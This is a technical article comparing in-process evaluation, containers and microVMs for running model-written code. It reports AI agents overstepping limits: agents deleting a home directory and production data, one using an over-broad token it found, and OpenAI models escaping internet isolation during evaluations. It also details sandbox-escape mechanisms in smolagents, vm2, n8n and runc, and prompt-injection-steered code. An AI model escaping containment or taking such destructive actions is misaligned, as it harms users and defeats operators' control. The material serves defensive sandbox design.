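# Running model-written code in the host process, in a container or in a microVM: how the isolation boundaries compare

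## What stands between model-written code and the host

Many programs built on large language models run code that the model has just written. A data-analysis assistant answers a question about a spreadsheet by writing a few lines of Python and running them. A coding agent, in which the model selects the tools and acts on their results, runs shell commands, tests and build scripts, sometimes for hours. The host is the machine and operating system on which these programs run, and the developer has to decide how much of it the model's code can access.

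In the simplest arrangement, in-process evaluation, the application passes the model's text to a function such as Python's eval or exec, which runs the code inside the application. In a container, the code runs in a group of ordinary processes, and the host's operating system gives them a restricted view of the machine. Docker, the best-known container product, uses a program called runc to set up its containers. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel. Amazon uses a program called Firecracker to run its Lambda service on microVMs.

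### Why model output counts as untrusted

Untrusted code is code that nobody has reviewed and that may do harm by mistake or by design. Model-written code is usually unreviewed because the application executes it seconds after the model produces it. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* argues that it may also do harm because a model follows the text it is given, and some of that text comes from users, web pages or files outside the developer's control. The resulting code therefore deserves no more trust than that text.

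Prompt-level filtering does not remove the problem. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, which draws on six months of the company's own attack exercises, reports that social engineering and gradual manipulation routinely defeat both guardrail prompts and second models that judge the first. Coding tools can hardly refuse to run unreviewed code either, since they execute arbitrary code by design, as NVIDIA notes in its guidance on sandboxing them.

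*Secure code execution*, Hugging Face's documentation for its agent library, lists four ways harmful code can arise: model error, a compromised model, instructions planted in a web page, and hostile users of a publicly accessible agent. To compare boundaries, it helps to sort harmful code by what it attempts once it runs, which gives three threats.

*Mistaken code* results when a model gets something wrong while carrying out a harmless request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In one, an agent trying to delete a file named `~` left the character unescaped. A Unix shell expands an unescaped tilde to the path of the user's home directory, so the agent deleted that directory. Such code doesn't need to exploit a vulnerability, because it does its damage with permissions it already has. *VeriHarm-Bench*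 (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for cases where the agent completes the task but does damage along the way, which leaves the user little reason to check for harm.

*Steered code* is code a model writes that carries out an attacker's instructions. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides those instructions in a web page, bug report or project file that the model reads. The attacker usually wants data or credentials, and so also needs a way to get them out. A hostile user of a public agent can type the instructions in directly.

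*Adversarial code* has a capable author who attacks the boundary itself. That author may be a human, a model someone has tampered with, or an ordinary model that pursues its task by unauthorised means. OpenAI acknowledges a case of the last kind in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). During internal cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, its models got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, exploited vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), which describes a microVM sandbox for coding agents, assumes that the agent is hostile and has full privileges inside the sandbox, whatever the reason for its hostility. The categories can overlap, since a planted instruction may include a working exploit, which makes the steered code adversarial too.

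The three threats differ considerably in frequency. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 199 incidents involving agents of all kinds, first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Of the 72 that caused harm in the wild, 62 had no attacker and only 2 were prompt injection. Of the 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on shipped products, 76 were prompt injection. Language models assigned these labels, which held up reasonably well when checked. An author agreed with all 30 in a random sample, and another model, working blind, agreed on whether an attacker was present in 66 of the 72 cases of harm in the wild.

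Such counts have a bias that relabelling cannot fix, because a deleted database is easier to notice than a quietly copied key. Zhong and colleagues found that in 8% of the reports where they could tell, the affected user never noticed the harm. Those cases were typically silent thefts of credentials found by security researchers, so 2 in 72 is probably too low for injection. Even so, current models still make the mistakes. Wang and colleagues rebuilt 96 of the incidents offline and ran agents based on five current models through them. One was a July 2025 incident in which a Replit coding agent deleted a customer's production database. The agents repeated the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs, against at most 1% in otherwise identical versions without the hazard.

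If those figures are roughly right, most of the harm so far involved no attack on an isolation boundary, and withholding a production password would have prevented more of it than a better sandbox. The case for a stronger boundary rests mainly on adversarial code, of which few cases have been recorded.

### Kernel, guest and monitor

A *process* is a running program with its own memory. The operating system and the processor map the same memory address to different physical memory in different processes, so one process cannot ordinarily read another's data. Libraries, plug-ins and evaluated code inside a process share one address space and have no such separation from each other.

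The *kernel* is the part of the operating system that controls the hardware and gives programs access to memory, files and the network. It runs in the processor's *kernel mode*, which allows every instruction. Programs run in *user mode*, in which the processor blocks instructions that would access devices directly or change how memory is mapped.

A program that needs something from outside its own memory makes a *system call*, which is a request to the kernel to do something such as open a file or send data. The processor switches to kernel mode at a fixed entry point, and the kernel checks the caller's permissions, carries out the request and returns to the program. Because the kernel has complete control of the machine, a bug in handling a request can give the caller that same control.

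A virtual machine adds a second kernel. The operating system and programs inside the virtual machine are called the *guest*. Intel and AMD processors have features that let the guest's kernel run directly on the hardware, in its own kernel mode, with access only to the memory and devices that the host has given it.

On Linux, *KVM* drives these features. It has been part of the host kernel since 2007. KVM runs the guest's instructions but emulates very little hardware. A program in user mode emulates the disks and network cards.

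That program, such as Firecracker or QEMU, is the *monitor process*. It uses KVM to create the virtual machine, supplies the machine's memory and emulates its devices. It runs on the host as an ordinary process, with whatever permissions the operator has left it.

In a *VM exit*, the processor stops running the guest and gives control to KVM. This happens when the guest does something the hardware cannot complete alone, such as writing to a register of an emulated device. KVM either handles the operation itself or passes it to the monitor process.

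*Virtio* is the standard that guests use to communicate with emulated devices. The guest's driver places requests in a queue in memory that the monitor process can also read, then notifies the monitor. The monitor therefore doesn't have to imitate the quirks of a real disk controller or network card.

### Four layers

*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compares five products for running AI-written code, including runc containers and Firecracker microVMs. It describes each as a stack of four layers, from top to bottom: the program, the kernel that answers its system calls, the runtime or monitor, and the host kernel. An *escape* occurs when the program gets past a boundary meant to stop it, either down the stack to the host or across to another customer's workload. In-process evaluation can be described with the same stack, but most of the layers are missing.

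| Layer | In-process evaluation | runc container | Firecracker microVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Part of the application's process | Separate process | Separate process inside the guest |
| Kernel it talks to | The host's | The host's | The guest's own |
| Runtime or monitor | None, apart from the language interpreter | runc, which sets the container up | One Firecracker process per microVM, working with KVM |
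| Host kernel | Shared and called directly | Shared and called directly | Shared, but reached through KVM and the monitor |

Code run in the host process shares everything with the application, including memory. Code in a container shares the host kernel. MicroVMs on one machine also share the host kernel, because KVM is part of it, but a program in a microVM makes system calls to the guest kernel instead.

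On the test machine that Andronchik and Lokhmakov used, the runc container reported the same kernel version as the host, whose kernel it shares, while the Firecracker guest reported a different and older one. If the host kernel has a bug that an ordinary program can trigger, the same bug is present for a program in the container, although the container's restrictions may still block the path to it. Exploiting such a bug in the guest kernel gives control of the guest, but KVM and the monitor process still separate the guest from the host.

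The runtime row somewhat overstates the container's protection. Runc prepares the restricted view, starts the program and exits. While the program runs, the host kernel enforces the restrictions that runc set up, and no runc code examines the program's system calls. Firecracker, by contrast, keeps running for as long as the guest does.

### One file and one packet

Suppose a Python program opens sales.csv, reads the first line and sends it in a single packet to an address on the internet. Python does this through a handful of system calls, which open the file, read from it, create a socket (the kernel's handle for network traffic) and send the packet.

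When a model-written program runs through exec inside the application, it makes its system calls from the application's process. The host kernel applies the application's permissions, so the program can open any file that the service's account can read. The host's filesystem code looks up the file name and copies the data, and its network code builds packets and passes them to the network card's driver. The first input under the program's control to reach the kernel is the arguments of the open call, a file name and some flags. The program may have done greater damage by then, because the application's API keys, database connections and perhaps other users' data are in the same address space, where the program can read them without a system call. The kernel also can't distinguish the program's requests from the application's, because both come from one process.

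Starting the program as a separate process on the host isolates it from the application's memory but not from the host's files and credentials. Local coding agents typically run code this way, with the user's own privileges. Of the six that Zhong and colleagues examined, three had sandboxing off by default, two had it on but offered to rerun failed commands outside the sandbox, and one had no sandbox.

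In a runc container, the same calls go to the same host kernel. The kernel uses namespaces to resolve the file name against the container's own directory tree, and a seccomp filter may reject a call before the kernel acts on it. Docker's default filter permits all the calls in this example. The packet passes through the container's virtual network interface and then through the host's networking, both of which are host kernel code. The program can reach its own memory, the files in the container's image, any host directory the operator has mounted, and any secret the operator has passed in, but it can't reach the application's memory. The program's input still first reaches the host kernel in the argument list of the first system call.

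In a Firecracker microVM, the guest kernel handles all the calls. It looks up sales.csv in the guest's filesystem, and if the contents are already in guest memory, the host isn't involved in the read. Otherwise, the guest kernel works out which disk blocks it needs, places a request in a virtio queue and notifies the device. The notification causes a VM exit, and KVM wakes the Firecracker process, which reads and checks the request, then makes its own system call to fetch the blocks from a disk-image file on the host. The name sales.csv never leaves the guest, and the host's filesystem code receives only a position and a length within one file that Firecracker had already opened.

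To send a packet, the guest kernel builds it, including its addresses, and places it in the virtual network card's queue. After another notification and VM exit, Firecracker copies the packet to a TAP device, a virtual network interface on the host. The host kernel's network code then has to process bytes that the guest composed, much as if they had arrived over a cable.

With a microVM, the host kernel receives guest-controlled input first in KVM, at a VM exit, and then in the system calls that the monitor makes on the guest's behalf. An ordinary program in the guest influences both only indirectly, because the guest kernel decides what goes into the queues. Code that has taken over the guest kernel can write anything to the queues, and this is the case to plan for if, as Prasakis assumes, the code has full privileges inside the sandbox. Even then, it can reach only the guest's memory and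 disk, plus any credentials placed in the guest.

That last item can matter more than the rest. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* describes, from the founder's account, how a coding agent at the software company PocketOS ran into a credentials problem while working on a test environment. The agent found an API token with far broader permissions than the token's purpose required, and one request to the cloud provider deleted a storage volume holding the live data and the backups. Running the agent in a microVM would not have prevented the deletion if it still had that token and an open network connection.

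Prasakis distinguishes a south boundary, towards the host, from a north boundary, towards the network. Containers and microVMs strengthen the south boundary. The operator has to add network rules to control where packets may go, whether the code runs in the host process, a container or a microVM. Missing network rules were among the four recurring failures in NVIDIA's exercises.

### What an attack surface measures

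The *attack surface* of a boundary is all the code and interfaces outside it that the untrusted code can send input to. For a container, it consists largely of the host kernel system calls that the filter allows. For a microVM, it consists of KVM, the emulated devices and the host code that handles the monitor's requests. Researchers estimate it by counting the system calls a filter permits, the device files a program can open, or the kernel features that respond when a test program tries them.

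Such a count gives an upper bound on the code an attacker can reach, but it doesn't measure how many bugs that code contains, as Andronchik and Lokhmakov caution about their own measurements. The expected number of exploitable bugs is roughly the amount of reachable code multiplied by the rate of such bugs in it. If one interface exposes 20,000 lines with one exploitable bug in every 10,000, and another exposes 200,000 lines with one in every 200,000, the first has two exploitable bugs and the second has one, even though the first exposes a tenth as much code. Years of testing and attack can lower the rate in old code, but a new device emulator may not have been through them.

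The total also counts a system call that returns the time the same as one that gives access to an entire subsystem. Similarly, ioctl, which carries device-specific commands, counts once no matter how many commands it supports. A feature can also be reachable without being exploitable, for instance because the kernel already has the fix. And a count of interfaces misses leaks through shared hardware, such as timing differences in a processor cache, which Andronchik and Lokhmakov leave out of their comparison.

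## Running model output inside the application's own process

Python's eval computes the value of one expression, such as `price * 1.2`, and exec runs a whole program. Code that an application runs through either one has no isolation boundary to cross, so counting an attack surface makes little sense.

### What eval and exec give the code

Model-written code can import any module the application has loaded and gets the application's own copy, with its current contents. If that module holds a database client, the code can send queries through it without a password, because the application has already logged in. The code can also read the process's environment variables, where deployment tools often put API keys. The kernel treats the code's system calls as the application's, so the code can start other programs and connect to machines on the internal network. It doesn't need to exploit a vulnerability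 to do any of this, because these are ordinary features of the language.

The code can change the process's state as easily as it can read it. A snippet can replace one of the application's functions with its own, and the replacement stays after the snippet has finished, so it also handles the next user's request. Code can also cause similar trouble by accident. A snippet that changes the working directory or a library's global settings affects everything else in the process. One that builds too large a table can use up the machine's memory, and Linux may then kill the whole application.

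Both functions accept a dictionary of the global names available to the code. Passing an empty one, as developers sometimes do as a precaution, achieves little because Python adds its built-in functions to it, including those that open files and import modules. A developer can prevent that by supplying an empty set of built-ins. The code then can't call `open` by name, but it can still follow references from the values it has to other objects in the process.

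Developers accept these risks partly for speed. Agents may run dozens of short snippets a minute, and start-up delays can exceed the running time of a snippet that takes 50 milliseconds. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) reports start-up times of about 300 milliseconds for a Docker container running without root privileges and about 100 for a Firecracker microVM. Running a snippet in-process avoids that delay and lets it work directly on a table the application has already loaded. But Wang and Zheng measured a start-up time of about 6 milliseconds for their own sandbox, which confines an ordinary separate process, so speed alone is a weak reason to run code inside the application.

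### Interpreters that walk the syntax tree

A restricted interpreter is meant to block dangerous operations while keeping the convenience of in-process evaluation. Python normally parses a program into a *syntax tree*, in which each operation is a node, and then compiles and runs the tree. In the tree for `math.sqrt(x) + 1`, the top node is an addition, and one of its branches is a call to the attribute `sqrt` of the name `math`. Instead of compiling the tree, a restricted interpreter goes through it node by node, carrying out the operations on its list of permitted ones and raising an error at any other.

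Smolagents, Hugging Face's library for agents that act by writing Python, has an interpreter of this kind, called the local Python executor. In version 1.13.0, it was the default way to run an agent's code. It allowed imports of eleven standard modules, such as math and datetime, plus any the developer added, and stopped a while loop after a million iterations.

Some of the executor's checks covered indirect routes. Python's random module, for example, contains a reference to os, the module that gives access to files and other programs. The executor raised an error if code tried to reach os through random.

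The executor can check only the operations that appear in the model's code. When that code calls `math.sqrt`, the real function runs outside the interpreter, which can check the arguments and the return value but not the function's internal operations. This matters for functions that call other functions or look up attributes on the caller's behalf, though not for a square root.

NVD's *CVE-2025-5120*, a July 2025 entry in the US government's vulnerability database, reports that code inside the executor of smolagents 1.14.0 could misuse allowed modules and functions to run arbitrary code on the host. Miggo's *CVE-2025-5120*, a security company's analysis of the patch, identifies two errors. First, the executor gave model-written code the real versions of some powerful built-in functions, including getattr, which fetches an object's attribute by name. Code could use getattr to get from an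 allowed module to a forbidden one. Second, the executor checked only the final value of an expression. If one built-in function called another internally, the code could obtain and use a forbidden object partway through, and the check passed as long as the expression ended in something harmless, such as a list.

The fix in version 1.17.0 wraps these functions so that the executor checks the result of each call. Another escape became public in September 2025. OSV's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025), an entry in an open vulnerability database, attributes it to incomplete checks on attributes whose names begin and end with double underscores. Python uses these internally, for instance to link an object to its class. The attacker needed a prompt injection to make the agent write the code, so the escape could come from code the agent was manipulated into writing as well as from a hostile user.

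In version 1.21.0, Hugging Face blocked calls to double-underscore methods but noted that the executor was still "not fully isolated". In March 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2026-4963* (2026) listed the fix for the September escape as incomplete in a development version of 1.25.0. The remaining gaps were in the functions that handle calls, `with` blocks and assignments such as `x += 1`. Each kind of node has its own handling code, and any of these pieces of code can lack a check. An exploit was already public, and the maintainers had not responded to the person who reported the problem.

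A 30 May 2026 copy of *smolagents@1.25.0*, a vulnerability list from the security company Snyk, showed three problems with no fixed version. One let code escape through an object that defines its own conversion to text. Another let code send requests to internal services through a networking module, which is hardly an escape because the developer must first authorise the module. It does show how much security depends on the list of allowed imports, which the consultancy NCC Group advises developers not to extend. Its *Autonomous AI Agents* recommends writing narrow tools for anything that involves a database or the internet, and using the generated Python for logic, arithmetic and text handling.

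Hugging Face has since lowered its claims for the executor. The documentation for version 1.13.0 called it "more secure" than the ordinary interpreter, though "certainly not watertight". *Python code executors*, the reference for version 1.26.0, states that it is "not a security sandbox" and directs developers with untrusted code to remote executors, which run the code in Docker or on a hosted service. By that description, an escape is a known limitation and arguably not a vulnerability, but an application that runs untrusted code in the executor is equally exposed.

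The executor can still catch mistakes. It raises an error if the model's code tries to delete a file through os, unless the developer has authorised os, and it stops accidental endless loops. Resource use is harder to control. Version 1.26.0 has a configurable time limit and a cap on printed output, but a program can do a great deal of damage within such limits. In Hugging Face's example, a developer allows the image library Pillow, and a short loop can then fill the disk with thousands of pictures. The number of operations is also a poor measure of memory or time, because a single operation can raise a number to an enormous power or multiply two huge matrices.

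### The same weakness in LangChain, vm2 and n8n

PALChain, a component of the LangChain agent library, has a model answer a question by writing a Python program, which PALChain then runs. Its protection was a list of forbidden names, which the developers extended after each bypass. GitLab's *CVE-2023-44467* (2023) records that an attacker could get around an earlier fix by importing modules, which the list did not cover. The developers then added the missing name, according to Miggo's *CVE-2023-44467*. Four months later, GitLab's *CVE-2024-27444* (2024) listed eight double-underscore names that PALChain still did not block.

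In June 2024, Exploit Intel's *CVE-2024-38459* (2024) listed that fix as incomplete too, because the package gave access to a Python interpreter without an opt-in step. Version 0.0.61 resolved this. Asking developers to opt in, rather than extending the list, makes the risk visible to them but doesn't contain the code.

JavaScript sandboxes have a similar record. The vm2 library runs untrusted code inside a Node.js process, the usual way to run JavaScript on servers. It gives the code a separate set of basic objects and wraps any object passed in from the application, so an escape usually starts with an application object that arrives unwrapped. In GCVE's *CVE-2026-43997* (2026), sandboxed code could obtain the application's own version of Object, from which most JavaScript objects inherit, and use it to escape. Version 3.11.0 fixed this flaw and the one in OSV's *CVE-2026-26332* (2026),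 which allowed an escape through SuppressedError, a recently added JavaScript error type.

Version 3.11.2 later fixed a newly added method that, according to Averlon's *CVE-2026-44008*, exposed objects from one side of the sandbox boundary to the other. The latest of these advisories, OSV's *GHSA-cfcw-xp6x-25gj* (August 2026), covers every version before 3.11.6. In each case, an attacker needed only a vulnerable version and the ability to run code inside the sandbox to run commands on the host.

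One of the escapes worked only on Node.js 25, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-26956* (2026). A filter that blocks every escape route in one version of the language may therefore miss one in the next, even if the filter hasn't changed.

The workflow-automation platform n8n connects applications and often holds credentials for them. Users can put short JavaScript expressions into workflow fields, and n8n checks these with a sanitizer before evaluating them. In February 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2026-27577* (2026) reported further escapes after an earlier one had been fixed. In July, GitLab's *CVE-2026-65591* (2026) described another escape, this one in the default expression engine, that let an attacker run code as the n8n process.

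Two more vulnerabilities followed on 8 September. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-86083* (2026) describes how an expression could replace a standard JavaScript function that n8n later used to generate code, so that the generated code could contain the attacker's instructions. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-86076* (2026) describes how an expression could replace the sanitizer. Both attacks are possible because the checker and the code it checks share a process and some objects. n8n versions 1.123.76, 2.37.7 and 2.38.2 fix both vulnerabilities.

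To exploit the February and July bugs, an attacker needed an account with permission to create or modify workflows. The bugs are relevant to model output when a model writes the expressions or the workflow, and much less so when it only produces text that passes through a workflow.

The platform also has code nodes, which run longer programs in a separate component called a task runner. In internal mode, n8n starts the runner as a child process under the same account. In external mode, the runner has its own container. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-0863* (2026), from the Spanish cybersecurity institute, describes an escape from the Python runner that could let an attacker take over the whole n8n instance in internal mode, but only the runner's container in external mode. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27495* (2026) reports the same difference for a bug in the JavaScript runner, though the attacker might still interfere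 with other tasks on an external runner. External mode greatly reduced what the attacker gained from each escape, but did not prevent either one.

### Why a list of forbidden names is hard to complete

In Python and JavaScript, almost every value is an object with references to other objects. A Python number refers to its class, the class to its ancestors, and a function to the global variables of the module that defined it. A JavaScript object usually leads to the constructor that made it, and from there to Function, which turns text into running code. The application's own objects are linked by the same kinds of references. Code that starts with a harmless value can often follow these references to an object that opens files or starts programs.

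A list of forbidden names blocks some links in this network, but an attacker needs only one path that remains. Some paths don't require a forbidden name in the code, because a library function follows the link itself. The n8n Python escape used string formatting and exception handling in this way. Python's string formatting can look up attributes named inside a string, and a check on the syntax tree treats that string as ordinary text.

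Allowlists, such as the one in smolagents, are stricter than blocklists but have a similar problem, because an allowed module can hold references to other modules, as random does to os. To make the list safe, whoever writes it would have to know everything that can be reached from each allowed object, in every version of every library.

Fixes for smolagents, PALChain and n8n each left another way to escape the restrictions, so developers have little reason to assume that the latest fix is complete. These advisories do not prove that a safe restricted interpreter is impossible, and the long list of fixes partly reflects the extra testing that popular projects attract.

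### Parsers and small expression languages

The difficulty goes away if the text cannot refer to an application object. Python's ast.literal_eval accepts numbers, strings, lists, dictionaries and a few other literal values. It parses the text into a syntax tree, as eval does, but raises an error if the tree contains a variable name, a function call or an attribute. It is enough when the model only has to return a list of column names or a set of chart options. JSON, a text format for structured data, would work equally well.

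Neither format protects against resource exhaustion. Python's documentation warns that a fairly small input to literal_eval can use up memory or overflow the interpreter's stack and crash the process, and that some inputs take excessive processor time. An application should limit the length of the text and, if a crash would cause serious problems, parse it in a separate process.

Some functions that load data can also run code. The best-known example is pickle, Python's format for saving objects, since loading a pickle file can run code chosen by whoever wrote it. Even an application that runs model code in a remote sandbox is at risk, because loading a pickled result can run the sandbox's code in the application's own process. Hugging Face therefore uses JSON by default and leaves pickle as an option for developers who fully trust the remote environment.

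A maths parser can hide the same problem. LangChain's symbolic mathematics component passed the model's formula to a SymPy function that used eval internally. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-374* (2026) records that attackers could run arbitrary code through that function.

When the model only has to express a calculation or a rule, such as `revenue - cost > 1000`, a small expression language can be enough. Like spreadsheet formulas, it might offer arithmetic, comparisons, the columns of a table and a dozen functions. Expressions can't reach the application's objects because the evaluator supports only these operations on plain data. A widely used example is CEL, which Google designed for rules and filters. CEL expressions can read the fields of a data record, but those fields contain data, not references to the application's objects.

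The guarantee depends on which functions the developer adds. If one of them returns a real Python object and the language allows dot notation for reading attributes, the original problem comes back. A function that fetches a web address gives every expression network access. Expressions can also use too much time or memory. CEL has no endless loops, so every expression finishes, but nested operations over long lists can take a long time. If a language supports exponentiation or repeating text, a dozen-character expression can need more memory than the machine has. The evaluator therefore has to limit the size of inputs and results as well as the number of steps.

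### WebAssembly, a memory boundary inside the process

An analyst's assistant often needs loops, functions and libraries, which small languages don't provide. WebAssembly, a compact instruction format that programs in C, Rust and other languages can be compiled to, can supply them inside the application's process. A WebAssembly program typically has one block of memory, and each address it uses is a position within that block. The runtime, which translates and runs the program, prevents any access outside the block. The program therefore cannot address the application's data, even if it has a memory bug.

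WebAssembly also has no instruction for making a system call. A program can call only its own functions and those that the application passes to it, so a program that receives no function for opening files cannot open them. The developer controls this part of the boundary by choosing and writing the functions that the application passes in, and a carelessly written one can give the program as much access as exec does.

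To run model-written Python this way, the application loads a complete Python interpreter compiled to WebAssembly, such as Pyodide. Every Python object the code can find belongs to that interpreter and sits within its block of memory. But Pyodide runs inside a JavaScript program and includes a bridge that lets Python use JavaScript objects, so the code may be able to reach whatever that program can. The developer therefore has to restrict the JavaScript side too. *smolagents 1.25.0* (Roucher, 2026) listed Pyodide together with Deno, a JavaScript runtime that denies access to files and the network unless the operator grants it. The reference for version 1.26.0 no longer includes that option among the available executors.

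WebAssembly runtimes can enforce resource limits more firmly than a Python interpreter that counts its own steps. The application can cap the size of the memory block, and several runtimes can stop a program after a set number of instructions or at a deadline. These limits are often off by default, and they don't cover work done by the functions the application passes in. Python packages with compiled parts need special builds to run in WebAssembly, and the code generally can't start other programs, which rules out most of what a coding agent does. That may be one reason only one of the 22 agent sandboxes Prasakis lists, Capsule, relies on WebAssembly.

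The boundary also depends on the runtime being correct. If its compiler omits or miscalculates a memory check, the program may be able to read and write the rest of the process's memory. Timing attacks on the processor can leak data from the same process even without such a bug. After an escape, the attacker has the application's memory, credentials and system-call rights, just as with exec, unless the whole application runs inside a container or microVM.

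## The runc container and the bugs in its runtime

The host kernel isolates a container according to the settings that runc applies when the container starts, so a bug in runc or a careless setting can expose the host even if the kernel has no flaw. Runc bugs affect many systems because, as LWN notes, Docker, Podman, Kubernetes and several other container tools use it.

### From the start command to the running program

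A container starts from an *image*, a package holding the program and the files it needs. Docker gives runc the unpacked image and a configuration that lists the mounts, limits and permissions. Runc starts a copy of itself as the container's first process and then restricts that process step by step. The steps run roughly in the order below, though the order of some later ones depends on the configuration.

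*Namespaces* give a group of processes their own version of a resource that all processes on the machine would otherwise share. A container normally gets its own process numbers, mounts, network interfaces and host name, so its programs can't see or stop the host's processes or use the host's network interfaces directly. Namespaces don't separate the system clock or the kernel's keyring, a store for cryptographic keys, so later steps have to protect them.

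*Control groups* limit how much memory and processor time the container can use and how many processes it can start. They protect the host and other containers from a runaway loop. Docker sets no memory limit by default.

To set up the *root filesystem*, runc mounts the image's files, adds any host directories the operator has chosen, and makes the result the container's root directory. The host's other files have no path inside the container. Runc also mounts /proc, where the kernel presents information and settings as files. Some of those settings apply to the whole machine, so runc makes some of the files read-only and masks others by mounting the null device, which is always empty, over them.

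Linux divides the authority of root, the administrator account, into about 40 separate powers called *capabilities*. Docker gives a container about a third of them by default. Root in the container can change a file's owner, for instance, but it can't load a kernel module, mount a filesystem or set the clock.

Runc then installs the seccomp filter. When the filter rejects a system call, the program gets an error, and the kernel code behind the call never runs.

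*AppArmor* and *SELinux* add access rules that apply even to root. Ubuntu uses AppArmor, and Red Hat's distributions use SELinux. Docker's default AppArmor profile blocks writes to most of /proc and /sys, a similar directory for devices and kernel settings. Runc applies the rules by writing the name of the AppArmor profile or the SELinux label to a file in /proc.

At the *handover*, runc changes to the configured working directory and makes a system call that replaces its own code with the container's program. The restrictions stay in force. If the operator later runs another command in the same container, such as with `docker exec`, a new runc process joins the container and repeats the last steps.

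### How much of the kernel stays open

Docker's default seccomp profile is an allowlist, so the kernel blocks any system call that the profile doesn't list. Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted 426 distinct call names in the allow rules of the Docker 29.5.2 profile. The profile allows 361 of them unconditionally and the other 65 only under some condition, such as the container holding a particular capability. These totals count some operations more than once, because the list covers several types of processor and includes the 32-bit versions of some calls.

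Docker's documentation instead gives the number of calls the profile disables, "around 44" out of more than 300. That figure dates from 2017 or earlier, since Andronchik and Lokhmakov quote it from a 2017 paper. The documentation's table of significant blocked calls now has 55 entries, though the profile blocks a few of them only for certain arguments. By either count, the profile leaves most system calls available. Docker calls it "moderately protective" and gives wide compatibility with applications as the reason.

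The filter also adds less protection than its length suggests. Many of the calls in Docker's table, including those that mount filesystems, load modules or reboot the machine, need a capability that an ordinary container lacks, so they would fail even without the filter. The filter makes more difference where the kernel has no such check. For example, it blocks calls that manage the shared keyring and stops programs from creating user namespaces, which Linux often allows without privileges. It also blocks io_uring, a fast interface for reading and writing, because attackers could use vulnerabilities in it to break out of containers. In 2026, Docker responded to a kernel bug by blocking sockets for the kernel's cryptographic interface.

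A seccomp filter can check a system call's number and the values passed with it, but it can't follow a pointer to data in the program's memory. It therefore can't allow a program to open one file but not another, because the file name is in memory. The same limit affects clone3, a newer call for creating processes, because its options are in a memory structure the filter can't read (Berrangé, 2021, *seccomp*). Docker's profile makes the kernel report that clone3 doesn't exist, so programs fall back on the older clone call, whose options the filter can check.

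Adding a capability to a container can also loosen the filter. In the source code of Moby, the open-source project behind Docker, if a container has a capability that covers the bpf call, the profile allows that call, which loads small programs into the kernel. An operator who adds the capability for a monitoring tool therefore removes both the capability restriction and the filter's block on the call.

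### Two earlier escapes

Runc has to work inside the container for a moment while it still has the host's privileges, and attackers have repeatedly exploited that moment.

In February 2019, the runc maintainer Aleksa Sarai announced a vulnerability that let a container overwrite the runc program on the host. Linux gives every process a reference in /proc to the program file it is running. When runc entered a container, that reference led to the host's copy of runc, and code in the container could use it to replace the file. The attacker's version then ran as root on the host. Canonical's *CVE-2019-5736* (2019) attributes the error to mishandling a file descriptor, the number a process uses to refer to an open file, and lists runc up to 1.0-rc6 and Docker before 18.09.2 as affected.

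The attack described in *CVE-2019-5736* (Sarai, 2019) worked when someone started a container from an image the attacker controlled, or used `docker exec` on a container to which the attacker had previously had write access. In both cases, any command run as root in the container was enough, even a harmless one chosen by the operator. Docker's default AppArmor policy did not block the attack. The fix makes runc clone its own program file before it enters the container, so that the container's reference to runc no longer leads to the host's file.

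The exec route applies to a common design for agent sandboxes, in which one container stays up for a whole session and the application uses exec to run each new snippet in it. An early snippet can alter the container, even if it was started from a trusted image, and the application then completes the attack by running the next snippet.

CVE-2024-21626, published in January 2024, was a file descriptor leak in runc, which still had a host directory open when it set the container's working directory. If the configured working directory pointed to that open directory, the container's program started outside its root filesystem and could reach the host's files. OSV's *GHSA-xr7r-f8xq-vfvv* (2024) lists versions 1.0.0-rc93 to 1.1.11 as affected.

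Here too, the attacker could use a malicious image or an exec into a running container. The exec route required the attacker to know the command's working directory and be able to replace it with a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another path. Coding agents often run every command from the same project directory, which makes the path easy to guess. Both routes also had variants that overwrote a program on the host. OSV gives the malicious-image attacks higher severity scores but describes the exec attacks as arguably more dangerous in practice, because the attacker doesn't have to persuade anyone to run a malicious image.

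Runc 1.1.12 closed the leak and added three protections against similar ones. Runc now checks that the working directory is inside the container, and it closes its own files just before the handover. Operators who could not yet update could block the basic attacks by always using the root directory as the working directory. For the exec variant that overwrote host programs, the only workaround OSV gave was never to use exec.

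### The three vulnerabilities of November 2025

*runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025), published on 5 November 2025, disclosed three more vulnerabilities. Each lets an attacker misdirect runc while mounting or writing files in /proc. The most useful target is a setting that names the program the kernel starts when a process crashes. The kernel runs that program outside any container with full privileges, so an attacker who can change the setting can take over the host. Another file in /proc accepts emergency commands, and writing to it can crash the machine.

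All three attacks depend on a race condition. Runc uses a path without properly checking that it leads to the intended file, and a second container that shares a mount with the first swaps that file for a link at the right moment.

CVE-2025-31133 is a flaw in how runc masks sensitive files. Runc covered them with what should have been the container's null device, but didn't properly check that it was. An attacker who replaced the device with a link could make runc mount a writable copy of a dangerous /proc file inside the container. GitLab's *CVE-2025-31133* (2025) describes a milder error in the same code. If the attacker deleted the null device, runc skipped the masking without reporting an error, and the container could read sensitive host information. This variant did not lead to an escape, because runc protects the crash setting by making it read-only rather than masking it. Every known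 version of runc had the flaw.

CVE-2025-52565 has a similar effect through the console, the terminal that runc connects to a container if the operator asks for one. OSV's *GHSA-qw9x-cqr3-wc7r* (2025) attributes the flaw to insufficient checks when runc mounts the console. Because runc mounted the console before it masked files or made them read-only, a misdirected mount gave the container a writable copy of a file that those later steps were meant to protect. The flaw goes back to version 1.0.0-rc3.

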